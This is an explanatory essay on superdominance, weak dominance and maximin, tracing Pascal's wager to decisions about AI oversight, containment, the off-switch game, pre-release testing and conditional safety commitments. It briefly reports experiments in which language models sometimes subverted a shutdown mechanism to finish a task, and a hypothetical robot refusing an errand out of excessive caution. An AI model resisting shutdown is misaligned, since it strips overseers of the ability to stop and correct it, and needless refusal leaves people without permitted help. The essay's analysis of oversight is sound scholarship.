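# Superdominance and the justification of safety measures when the probability of harm is unknown

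## What superdominance is and how it applies to a safety decision

In decision theory, one option superdominates another when its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best outcome and it does strictly better in at least one possible situation. The term comes from the philosophical literature on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person who cannot find out whether God exists should still bet that God does.

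Superdominance matters for safety because it involves no probabilities. Suppose a laboratory has built a new system, perhaps software that acts on its own or a reactor of untried design, and nobody can say how likely it is to do serious harm. The laboratory can apply safeguards. These include oversight, in which people monitor the system, approve what it does or stop it, and containment, which restricts the system's access to the world. A critic may object that nobody has shown the danger to be likely. If a safeguard superdominates going without it, the laboratory can reply that the choice does not depend on how likely the harm is. It is harder to say how often real safeguards superdominate their alternatives, as a small table of numbers shows.

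### Choosing with and without probabilities

A decision table has a row for each act the chooser could take and a column for each state, meaning a way the world might be. Each cell gives the utility of the outcome determined by that act and state, which is a number representing how much the chooser values the outcome.

Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, distinguishes two kinds of choice that such a table can represent. In a decision under risk, the chooser assigns a probability to every state and can therefore calculate each act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding the results. For example, a game might cost a dollar to play and pay three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. Playing nets 2 on heads and −1 on tails, so its expected utility is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Declining has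 a utility of 0, so one should play. If the prize were two dollars, playing would also have an expected utility of 0, and either choice would be acceptable.

Whether to play depends on the probability of heads as well as on the prize. If p is that probability, the three-dollar game has an expected utility of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one third. Someone who has no value for p cannot calculate the expected utility and faces a decision under uncertainty, in the technical sense of a choice in which the chooser knows the possible outcomes but assigns no probabilities to the states.

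Sometimes the possible outcomes are enough to decide between options without knowing their probabilities. In Hájek's example, a magician is about to toss a coin that may be fair, two-headed, two-tailed or biased to any degree, and the bettor doesn't assign a probability to heads. Betting is free, and a correct bet wins a dollar. The person offering the bets also pays an extra dollar on any bet on heads, however the coin lands.

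| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on heads | 2 | 1 |
| Betting on tails | 0 | 1 |

A bet on heads pays 2 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while a bet on tails pays 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. Betting on heads superdominates betting on tails because its worst payoff equals the best payoff from betting on tails, and it pays more if the coin lands heads. Hájek thinks it clear that one should bet on heads. No information about the coin could have made tails the better bet, because for any probability p of heads, the expected utilities are 1 + p for the bet on heads and 1 − p for the bet on tails.

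### Strict dominance, weak dominance and superdominance

Superdominance is easy to confuse with similar relations. Let u(A, s) be the utility of act A in state s.

- Act A strictly dominates act B when u(A, s) is greater than u(B, s) in every state.
- Act A weakly dominates act B when u(A, s) is at least as great as u(B, s) in every state, and greater in at least one.
- Act A superdominates act B when the lowest utility A can yield is at least as great as the highest utility B can yield, and u(A, s) is greater than u(B, s) in at least one state.

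Strict and weak dominance compare two acts state by state, while superdominance compares the worst outcome of one act with the best outcome of the other across all states. An act that superdominates another also weakly dominates it, because an act whose worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best cannot do worse in any state. The converse fails, even for strict dominance. Suppose A yields 10 in the good state and 1 in the bad state, while B yields 9 and 0. A strictly dominates B but does not superdominate it, because the 1 that A yields in the bad state is less than the 9 that B yields in the good state.

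Someone who defends a precaution as never worse and sometimes better, whatever the world is like, is claiming weak dominance. Superdominance is much more demanding, so showing weak dominance is not enough to establish it.

These relations depend only on the order of the utilities, not on the size of the differences between them. Replacing the 2 in the coin table with 2,000 would not change the relation between the bets. This looks like an advantage for safety decisions, since people who cannot say how probable a disaster is often cannot say how bad it would be either.

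### Pascal's first wager

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a mathematician who helped found probability theory, died before finishing a defence of Christianity, and editors published his notes for it as the *Pensées*. His wager is on two pieces of paper headed "Infinite, nothing". The handwriting covers both sides and runs in all directions, with many erasures and afterthoughts, and scholars still disagree about how many arguments the pages contain.

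The earliest of them goes roughly as follows. Either God exists or God does not, and reason cannot settle which. Everyone has to bet, because a person has to live in one way or the other. Since reason gives no guidance, one should consult one's happiness, and Pascal writes of the bet on God: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." One should therefore wager that God exists. According to Finnigan, in *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, most recent commentators take wagering to mean committing oneself to a way of life (attending mass, taking holy water) that clears the obstacles to faith, as opposed to believing at will. On that reading the wager is an ordinary act and fits easily into a decision table.

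In *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972), the philosopher Ian Hacking used modern decision theory to analyze Pascal's text and found three arguments in it, all of them valid. He repeated this verdict in *The Emergence of Probability*, in the chapter *The great decision (1658?)* (2013 in the online edition), where he credits Pascal with showing that reasoning about games of chance can apply to questions that don't involve dice or cards. On Hacking's reading, Pascal first argues from dominance, meaning that one act is better no matter what the world is like. The blog essay *About the Text* (2021) follows Hacking's account of the other two arguments. If the reader rejects the dominance argument, Pascal adds a premise about chances and argues from expected utility, first with equal chances for and against God and then with any chance above zero.

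Edward McClennen, in a 1994 essay on the wager and finite decision theory, read the opening argument as something stronger than dominance, and Finnigan credits him with coining "superdominance" for it. Hájek draws up the table that goes with this reading:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | Everything gained | Status quo |
| Wagering against God | Misery | Status quo |

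The worst result of wagering for God is the status quo, which is also the best result of wagering against God. If God exists, wagering for God does far better, but this stage of the argument doesn't depend on how much better. Pascal introduces the wager's famous infinite reward only when he turns to probabilities.

Finnigan notes that McClennen's original definition lacked the clause requiring A to do strictly better than B in at least one state. Hájek labels the version that includes it "superdominance+" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. The clause excludes only the case in which both acts yield the same utility in every state, because if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's best and A is nowhere strictly better, all the utilities must be equal. Whether the relation obliges anyone to act is a separate dispute. Hájek (2012), in *Blaise and Bayes*,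 holds that the argument remains invalid even when he strengthens it in two respects.

McClennen thought that Pascal had a further argument for people in radical uncertainty. According to Jordan's (1998) summary in *Pascal's wager revisited*, such a person should give the alternatives equal probabilities and calculate expected utilities in the usual way. McClennen therefore attributes to Pascal two different responses to ignorance, one that uses no probabilities and one that assigns equal probabilities to the alternatives.

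Pascal was probably not the first to reason in this way. Finnigan finds the same pattern in the Apaṇṇaka Sutta, a record of teachings that scholars date to about 400 BCE, in which the Buddha advises householders who cannot tell whether rebirth according to one's conduct is real. Those who accept the doctrine can expect to behave well, and the wise will praise them for it in this life. Those who reject it can expect to behave badly and to earn censure. If the doctrine is true, a good or a bad rebirth follows as well. Accepting it superdominates rejecting it, because the person who accepts it and turns out to be wrong still has the praise, while the person who rejects it and turns out to be right still has the censure. The acceptor comes out ahead even in the state where the feared thing is unreal, and the argument leans on that. (Finnigan doubts that the argument binds anyone in the end.)

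Pascal's table has no such margin, because the two outcomes in the right-hand column, where God does not exist, are tied. He saw at once that a reader might dispute the tie. His imagined opponent answers that he may "wager too much", since if God does not exist, a life of piety has deprived him of worldly pleasures. Hacking says of the libertine Pascal had in mind, "He likes sin." If the libertine's life is better when God does not exist, both superdominance and weak dominance fail. Pascal did not defend the tie at this point, but moved on to chances and stakes.

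Paul Saka makes the same point with numbers in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*. He gives the believer an infinite reward if God exists and 250 units of happiness if not, and he gives the unbeliever infinite punishment or 200 units. The believer's worst outcome, 250, is better than the unbeliever's best, 200, so the table satisfies the condition for superdominance. Saka, however, explains that believers do better whether or not God exists, which compares the two within each state and so amounts to strict dominance. Either way, as he says, the argument fails if the atheist is a happy hedonist or the believer a miserable puritan, because the unbeliever then has the larger figure if God does not exist.

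Pascal took the opposite position at the end of the passage, claiming that the pious gain even in this life, through honesty, gratitude and friendship. If he is right, the worst outcome of wagering for God is strictly better than the best outcome of wagering against, a relation Hájek calls "superduperdominance", and wagering for God is hardly a gamble. The argument then depends entirely on whether the table describes people's prospects correctly.

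### From the wager to a safeguard

Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, quotes the Christian writer Arnobius, who argued in about 300 CE that believing in a promised future carries "no danger" if the promise proves empty, while disbelief carries "the greatest loss" if it proves true. Franklin observes that this argument has the same form as the precautionary principle, a family of principles that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. He rewrites it as an argument for cutting carbon emissions. In his version, cutting emissions carries no danger if the warnings are groundless, while ignoring the warnings means losing much of the world's dry land if they are sound.

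In his paraphrase, Franklin concedes that carbon reduction may bring "some inconvenience". Even a small inconvenience defeats a dominance argument, because inaction then has the better outcome if the warnings are groundless. His other comparison, with engineers who protect nuclear power plants, raises the same difficulty. Those engineers have to decide which risks justify spending money on precautions, and Franklin has them do it using probabilities grounded in the available evidence.

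In a simple example, a developer has a system that is either harmless or dangerous, and can contain it completely or release it without restraint. An outcome with no gain or loss scores 0, and the harm from releasing a dangerous system scores −100.

Table 1

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | 0 | 0 |
| Release | 0 | −100 |

The table follows the same pattern as McClennen's, except that wagering for God can win everything, while containment can only prevent a loss. The worst outcome of containing the system is 0, which is also the best outcome of releasing it, and containment does strictly better if the system is dangerous. Containing therefore superdominates releasing, so the developer doesn't need to ask how likely the danger is.

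This result depends heavily on the zeros in Table 1, though. In the top row, the zero under "Dangerous" means that containment never leaks, and the zero under "Harmless" means that it costs nothing to build or run. The zero for releasing a harmless system means that release produces nothing of value that containment would forgo. Disconnecting an old program that nobody uses may fit Table 1 well enough, because the organisation that owns it gains nothing by leaving it on the network. But most systems exist because somebody expects to benefit from them. If the value of releasing a harmless system is 1 instead of 0, containment is worse in that column, so it neither superdominates nor weakly dominates, however large the harm in the other column.

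Going without a safeguard ordinarily turns out best when the system is harmless, and using the safeguard ordinarily turns out worst when the system is dangerous. In those cases, superdominance requires that a dangerous system with the safeguard turn out at least as well as a harmless system without it. This is a demanding condition. A seat belt does not meet it, because crashing with a belt on is worse than arriving safely without one.

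One advantage of oversight over containment is that it leaves the system running. Suppose a harmless system yields a benefit of 100, and people can monitor it without reducing that benefit. If the system is dangerous, they notice in time to prevent most, but not all, of the harm.

Table 2

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100 | −20 |
| Release | 100 | −100 |

Monitoring weakly dominates unrestrained release because it is equally good in the harmless state and better by 80 in the dangerous one. It does not superdominate release, because its worst outcome, −20, is far below release's best outcome, 100. Even if monitoring prevented all harm and the −20 became 0, its worst outcome would still fall 100 short. For monitoring to superdominate, a monitored dangerous system would have to deliver the full benefit of a harmless one.

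This may seem an odd objection to monitoring, because a developer choosing between the rows of Table 2 cannot also choose the column, and the system could turn out to be harmless whether or not the developer monitors it. Decision theorists commonly accept weak dominance as a reason for choice. Finnigan describes picking an act that dominates all the others, when there is one, as a standard rule, and by that rule the developer should monitor, again without needing any probability. But comparing the acts column by column assumes that the states are independent of the acts, as Hájek makes explicit in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and the comparison can mislead if the safeguard itself changes the probability of danger. Superdominance is less vulnerable to this problem, because every outcome of the favoured act is at least as good as every outcome of the other, whichever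 state the act helps to bring about.

The assumption that monitoring is free is harder to defend, because monitors need salaries, approvals take time, and a system that waits for permission gets less done. Suppose these losses total 10 when the system is harmless, and that there is a further option of halting the system altogether.

Table 3

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −100 |
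| Monitor | 90 | −20 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

No act in Table 3 dominates another, even weakly. Release beats monitoring by 10 if the system is harmless and loses to it by 80 if the system is dangerous. Halting is the best act if the system is dangerous and the worst if it is harmless. A cost equal to a tenth of the benefit has removed every dominance relation, and a cost of 1 would have done the same, because dominance depends only on which of two numbers is larger. This means the developer doesn't have to say how bad a disaster would be, but it also means a great reduction in harm can't make up for a trivial expense.

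Four positions on safeguards lead to different conclusions about Table 3. Someone who relies on dominance alone can't recommend any of the acts. Someone who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best, halts the system, since halting can do no worse than 0. Someone who follows minimax regret measures how far each act can fall short of the best available outcome in the same state, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. That act is monitoring, which falls short by at most 20, compared with 100 for releasing or halting. Someone who assigns probabilities despite the thin evidence releases the system if danger seems unlikely enough, halts it if danger seems nearly certain, and monitors it over a wide range in between.

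## The case for justifying oversight by dominance alone

Since dominance gives no advice about Table 3, a defender of oversight who wants to do without probabilities has to show that real safeguards resemble those in Tables 1 and 2. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. If the system is harmless, applying the safeguard costs nothing that matters.
2. If the system is dangerous, applying the safeguard leads to less harm than going without it.
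3. The system is either harmless or dangerous, and applying the safeguard does not affect which.
4. If one act is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one, a person should prefer it, however likely or unlikely each state is.
5. So the developer should apply the safeguard, whatever the odds.

The first three premises amount to weak dominance, as with monitoring in Table 2, and the fourth moves from weak dominance to a recommendation. Superdominance would make the third premise unnecessary, but it would require a much stronger second premise. Few safeguards could satisfy that stronger premise, so the argument is more persuasive when it relies on weak dominance.

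This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the writers on AI discussed below uses the word superdominance or sets out all the premises. Winter and Bullock come closest in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to build up the expertise, legal powers and information channels they would need to regulate well later. Their measures include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and tests of new models before release. In a LawAI post announcing the essay, also titled *Radical Optionality* (2026), they say these policies would make AI safer without significantly harming innovation, which is close to the first premise. They state the conclusion in a preview of the essay, where they argue that optimists and pessimists about AI should agree on building this capacity, even if they later disagree about how to use it.

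Winter and Bullock do not rely on dominance alone, however. They assume a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and they accept that taxpayers will bear the cost of preparing for it. If progress stalls, they concede, most of the preparation will have been redundant, so a government that prepared will be worse off than one that did not. They argue from expected value that a 5% chance of improving so great a transition justifies the money, even with a 95% chance of wasting it. The first premise may therefore be true of AI companies, whose burdens they call negligible, but it is false of the government that pays.

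A different argument about AI draws on Pascal's later appeal to infinite stakes. In the version Leben examines in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, any plausible chance of an infinite loss, such as the destruction of humanity, outweighs every finite gain. Unlike an argument from dominance, this requires a judgement that the chance is high enough to count as plausible. Leben points out that humanity might also perish because it lacked advanced AI. If both catastrophes are plausible, he reasons, the infinite losses cancel out and the ordinary benefits of AI favour building it. His point raises a difficulty for the first premise even if one rejects the arithmetic with infinities, because a safeguard that delayed a useful system could lead to large losses.

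Much therefore depends on what "nothing that matters" means. Few safeguards have no downside, so a defender may prefer to treat any loss below some small amount as zero. This seems reasonable if an approval step reduces the value of a system from 100 to 99. But a hundred such steps, each negligible on its own, would use up the whole benefit.

Another way to discount the downsides of oversight is to rank safety above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes such a ranking for shutdown commands. It uses a lexicographic utility, which compares outcomes on the most important value first and uses the next value only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second.

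Suppose a developer applied this idea to safeguards in general, ranking harm first and cost second. Dominance would still fail, because when the system is harmless the outcomes tie on harm and the less costly one ranks higher. But the safeguard would still be justified for anyone who gives danger a probability above zero, since even the smallest reduction in expected harm would outrank any cost. Such a rule would be hard to follow in practice. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "don't kill" above all its other instructions and may therefore refuse to fetch a coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown commands largely escape this problem because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

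### No-regret measures in climate policy

A less extreme way to defend the first premise is to look for precautions that are worth taking even if the harm never occurs, as some climate policies are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in the glossary of its 2001 assessment, defined a no-regrets policy as one that brings society a net benefit whether or not the climate changes. This net benefit excludes any climate damage that the policy avoids. Insulating buildings is a common example, since it can save more in fuel than it costs.

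Suppose an insulation programme yields a net saving of 5 in any climate and reduces the damage from severe warming by a further 2.

| | Little warming | Severe warming |
|---|---|---|
| Insulate | 5 | −93 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 |

Insulating strictly dominates doing nothing, because it is better by 5 in one state and by 7 in the other. Strict dominance is more than the argument requires, and a government could act on it without taking any view about the climate. But insulating does not superdominate doing nothing, because −93 is far below 0.

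Some safeguards on AI may have the same structure. Logging everything a system does may help engineers find ordinary faults, and securing a model against theft protects the developer's investment as well as the public. If these gains exceed the costs, the developer is better off with the safeguards even when the system is harmless, just as the Buddha's householder is praised by the wise even if there is no rebirth.

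A familiar objection from the debate about insulation is that owners would already have done the work if it really saved them money, and the same applies to a developer who has no log. Either the measure has drawbacks that its advocates have overlooked, or something is preventing a worthwhile investment. The second does happen. A landlord may decline to insulate because the tenant pays the heating bill, and a developer may underinvest in security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. In such cases, the measure dominates from society's point of view but not from that of the landlord or developer, who would bear a net loss.

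The IPCC's definition also covers only one unknown, what happens to the climate. Suppose that insulating a house costs 1,000 and saves 100 a year. Over fifteen years the owner gains 500 whatever happens to the climate, but if the house stands for only five years, the owner loses 500. An analyst who calls the measure free of regret has to assume that most houses will stand long enough, and so has to use probabilities, though not the disputed ones about climate. A defender of oversight can do the same by averaging a safeguard's cost over well-understood contingencies and leaving the probability of danger unspecified. This compromise is reasonable, but the defender can no longer claim to need no probabilities.

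### The off-switch game

The most precise case for a dominance argument about AI comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when an AI would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the plan is, while the human knows.

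Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −50 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the plan if it is worth +10 and stops it if it is worth −50.

| | Plan worth +10 | Plan worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −50 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 |

Deferring weakly dominates both alternatives. It matches acting when the plan is good and switching off when the plan is bad, and it does better than each of them in the other case. It also superdominates switching off, because its worst outcome, 0, equals the best outcome of switching off. It does not superdominate acting, because acting can yield 10. The comparison with acting matters more to a defender of oversight, since the usual alternative to supervising a system is letting it run unsupervised.

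The robot makes the choice in this game, but the utilities are the human's, so the same table can represent a developer deciding whether to build in an approval step. The table assumes that the system will actually wait and stop. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

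Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their result in terms of expected utility. If p is the probability that the plan is bad, acting is worth 10 − 60p and deferring is worth 10 − 10p. Deferring gains 50p over acting and 10 − 10p over switching off, both positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. They measure the robot's incentive to defer by the smaller gain. This incentive is largest when p is one sixth, where acting and switching off are worth the same to the robot, and it falls to zero as the robot becomes certain that the plan is good or that it is bad. They also prove that, for any distribution of values for the plan, the incentive to defer to a rational human is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

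Deferring dominates only if the human's decision tracks the value of the plan. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would be a lottery between acting and switching off, and the robot could do at least as well by picking the better of the two. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) defines an irrational human as one who always makes the worse choice. Deferring to such a human would yield 0 if the plan is good and −50 if it is bad, so acting would weakly dominate deferring, and switching off would superdominate it. Benavoli and colleagues consider such a human unrealistic, but more ordinary failings are enough to remove dominance.

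Suppose the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 9 on average if the plan is good and −5 if it is bad. If instead the human never errs but asking reduces utility by 1, deferring is worth 9 and −1. Under either assumption, deferring does worse than acting if the plan is good and worse than switching off if the plan is bad, so it dominates neither. It can still have the highest expected utility, depending on p. The table below gives the break-even probabilities, at which deferring and each alternative have equal expected utility.

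| Supervision | Good plan | Bad plan | Beats acting if p is | Beats switching off if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerring and free | 10 | 0 | above 0 | below 100% |
| Wrong one time in ten | 9 | −5 | above 2.2% | below 64% |
| Unerring, but asking costs 1 | 9 | −1 | above 2% | below 90% |

These ranges are wide enough that a developer unsure whether p was 10% or 40% would defer in every case. But a developer who could not rule out a p of 1% might not, and the original argument was supposed to hold for any probability.

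Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. If β is 10, the human would block the good plan about 27% of the time but allow the disastrous one in fewer than 1% of cases. This model seems right for mistakes caused by haste or inattention, but much less so for a plan whose danger is hard to recognise.

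"The Off-Switch Game" shows that if a robot's beliefs about a plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer equals σ²R − |μ|C. R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better to defer when the first term is larger, which happens when the robot is very unsure or the human is very discerning. The paper illustrates the opposite case with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

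A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain. But in the paper's calculations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more readily but produce less value, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game so that the robot learns what the human wants from a record of her past choices. If the human is rational, deferring is always optimal for a robot that is uncertain about her preferences, and exactly as good as the best alternative for a robot that already knows them. If her judgement is noisy, deferring is never optimal for a robot that has no uncertainty, and an uncertain robot should defer only if the expected payoff of deferring is at least as high as that of acting or doing nothing. In a thousand simulated games, each with a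 record of thirty noisy choices, a robot that formed a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred.

If the robot incurs a penalty for asking, the results for the rational human change too. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. In the example above, it defers only if p is between 2% and 90%. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role should avoid penalising the robot for consulting them.

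Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who cannot always trade off her values, such as speed and fairness, and so may rank neither of two options above the other. If forced to choose, she may choose differently on different days, and the robot will mistake this for noisy judgement. They would let her report that she cannot compare the options. If she can do so and is rational, neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring. This result is weaker than weak dominance, since an option can be undominated simply because nobody can compare it with the others. It shows that oversight is not plainly inferior to the alternatives, but not that anyone must choose it.

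### Good's theorem and the case for testing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their first theorem to the result that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who can use it before choosing, which the British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. They make the comparison because an unerring human in effect tells the robot whether the plan is good. Good's result seems to justify testing any system before release, however improbable the danger.

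The proof is short. Without a test, the chooser has to pick one act and keep to it whatever the result would have been. With a test, the chooser can pick the best act for each result. Since one way of using the test is to ignore it and choose the same act as before, the chooser can't do worse on average. In symbols, where a is an act, e a test result and E[u(a) | e] the expected utility of the act given the result:

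max over a of Σ P(e) E[u(a) | e] ≤ Σ P(e) max over a of E[u(a) | e]

The two sides are equal if the chooser would do the same thing after every result. Otherwise the test has positive value.

Suppose that releasing a system is worth 100 if it is harmless and −100 if it is dangerous, and that halting it is worth 0. A free test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones. If the probability of danger is 20%, releasing without a test has an expected utility of 80 − 20 = 60. With the test, 72% of all systems are harmless and pass, while 2% are dangerous and pass. Releasing only if the system passes therefore has an expected utility of 72 − 2 = 70, so the test is worth 10.

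The gain from testing first and obeying the result is only an expected gain. This policy does not weakly dominate releasing at once, because a harmless system that sets off the alarm yields 0 when releasing it would have yielded 100. If the test never erred, the policy would weakly dominate immediate release, for the same reason that deferring to an unerring human is weakly dominant in the off-switch game.

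Good's theorem applies to every probability of danger, but it doesn't rescue the claim that the argument holds "whatever the odds", because the best way to use the test depends on that probability. Below 10%, an alarm is more likely to be a mistake than a true warning, and the chooser does best to release the system regardless. Above 90%, a clear result is more likely to be wrong than right, and the chooser does best to halt regardless. The chooser should follow the test only when the probability is between the two. Someone with no probability for danger therefore doesn't know how to act on the result, even though they know the test would be worth having for someone who did. The theorem also applies only when the test is free and leaves the system as it was, so it doesn't cover a test that itself causes harm.

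The theorem can fail for someone who has a set of probabilities rather than a single one. This exception is important because people with little evidence are often in that position. Benavoli and colleagues report that some critics object to the off-switch framework on this ground, because they think an AI should use sets of probabilities when it lacks the information for precise ones.

Suppose an engineer has two identical-looking devices, knows that exactly one is dangerous, and picks one by tossing a fair coin. Releasing the chosen device has a utility of 100 if it is harmless and −80 if it is dangerous, so the expected utility of release is 10, against 0 for halting. A free and perfectly reliable test will show a green or a red light, but nobody knows whether the manufacturer wired green to mean harmless or dangerous. The engineer considers any probability from 0 to 1 admissible for green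 meaning dangerous.

Before the test, the probability of danger is exactly one half. After a green light, the device is dangerous only if the wiring is reversed, so the probability of danger could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same after a red light. Statisticians call this dilation, because the range of probabilities widens whichever result comes in. If the engineer judges an act by its lowest expected utility across the range, releasing is now worth −80, so the engineer halts, which has a utility of 0. The engineer can foresee this before looking at the light, and would give up as much as 10 units of utility to avoid a free test.

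A defender of testing can reply that the engineer's cautious rule is at fault, since for any single probability of reversed wiring the test would do no harm on average. Another reply is that the engineer could decide in advance to ignore the light and keep the expected 10. Both replies are fair, but they require the engineer to settle on a probability or make a binding plan, and neither step was part of the original argument.

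### Conditional commitments

A popular design for AI policy also relies on binding plans, with a developer or government promising to act only if a stated sign of danger appears. In a 2024 essay in Time, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory credits Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others with recommending such "if-then commitments", which come into force when tests find that an advanced system has crossed a red line. The organisation proposes extending the idea to states through a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also recommends. Signatories would halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, likewise proposes agreed red lines with a planned response, such as reporting to the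 government or turning the model off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends waiting for demonstrations of capability before adopting security measures, while supporting innovation throughout.

Such a commitment has most of its downside only when there is a sign of danger, so it comes close to satisfying the first premise. How close depends on how reliable the sign is. The table uses the same values as the testing example, but separates cases where the sign is right from cases where it is wrong.

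| | Harmless, no sign | Harmless, sign | Dangerous, sign | Dangerous, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt if the sign appears | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Never halt | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Halt now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If harmless systems never show the sign, the second column can be removed and the commitment weakly dominates never halting. It does not superdominate, because its worst outcome is still below 100. If dangerous systems always show the sign, the last column can be removed and the commitment superdominates halting now, since it can do no worse than 0. Critics who think the commitment goes too far will therefore point to false alarms, and those who think it too lax will point to dangers that give no warning. A stricter red line reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, so choosing where to draw it involves some view of how likely each error is.

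Running the tests also uses resources even if no sign of danger ever appears, and the table applies only to a developer that keeps its promise. Under commercial pressure, a developer may weaken the promise before having to act on it. Making the promise binding prevents this, but it also removes the freedom to ignore the test result, on which Good's theorem depends. With the imperfect test described earlier and a 1% probability of danger, expected utility is 98 for a developer that may ignore an alarm and 89 for one that must halt after every alarm. At 20%, the binding promise doesn't lower expected utility, because the developer would have halted after an alarm anyway.

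The proposed treaty also shows how hard it is to keep probabilities out of the trigger for a halt. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's plan, a laboratory could keep developing more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the organisation gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of danger cannot apply that test. A red line based on what a system can do, such as copying itself to other computers without permission, does not require this estimate, because testers can check whether the system does it. But someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a halt.

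## The case for guarding against the worst outcome

Maximin compares acts only by their worst outcomes. Under this rule, the developer in Table 3 should halt, because the worst outcome is 0 for halting, −20 for monitoring and −100 for releasing. Unlike dominance, maximin gives an answer whenever the chooser can rank the outcomes.

The rule never contradicts superdominance. If A superdominates B, the worst outcome of A cannot be worse than the worst outcome of B:

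min over s of u(A, s) ≥ max over s of u(B, s) ≥ min over s of u(B, s)

Someone who follows maximin therefore never ranks A below B, but may rank them equally. In the off-switch game, deferring to an unerring human superdominates switching off, but both have a worst outcome of 0, so they tie under maximin. A common fix, which economists call leximin, is to compare the next-worst outcomes whenever the worst ones tie. Under leximin, a superdominating act always ranks above the act it superdominates.

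Like superdominance, maximin ignores how much outcomes differ, which can lead to strange results. If releasing a harmless system were worth a million instead of 100, and monitoring a dangerous one meant a loss of 0.01 instead of 20, the developer would still have to halt.

### From Wald to Gardiner

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s for decisions made without prior probabilities for the possible states of nature. He framed it as minimising the largest expected loss, and he drew on John von Neumann's theory of two-player games. Guarding against the worst makes obvious sense in a game because the opponent wants the player to lose. That reason doesn't apply when the uncertainty is about the state of the world, so maximin needs a different defence there.

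John Rawls argued for guarding against the worst outcome in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it, and argued that they would choose principles that protect them if they ended up at the bottom. He thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, was not a good rule in general but suited people who have no reliable probabilities, who care very little for anything above the minimum they can be sure of, and whose other options include outcomes they could hardly accept.

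Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), used Rawls's conditions to give the precautionary principle a definite meaning. Governments had widely adopted the principle by then without agreeing on what it meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which around 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

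Gardiner's version tells people to follow maximin when four conditions hold:

- **No reliable probabilities.** Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- **Little concern for further gains.** The choosers care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **Unacceptable alternatives.** The options that maximin rejects have outcomes the choosers cannot accept.
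- **Realistic threats.** The choosers consider only credible outcomes.

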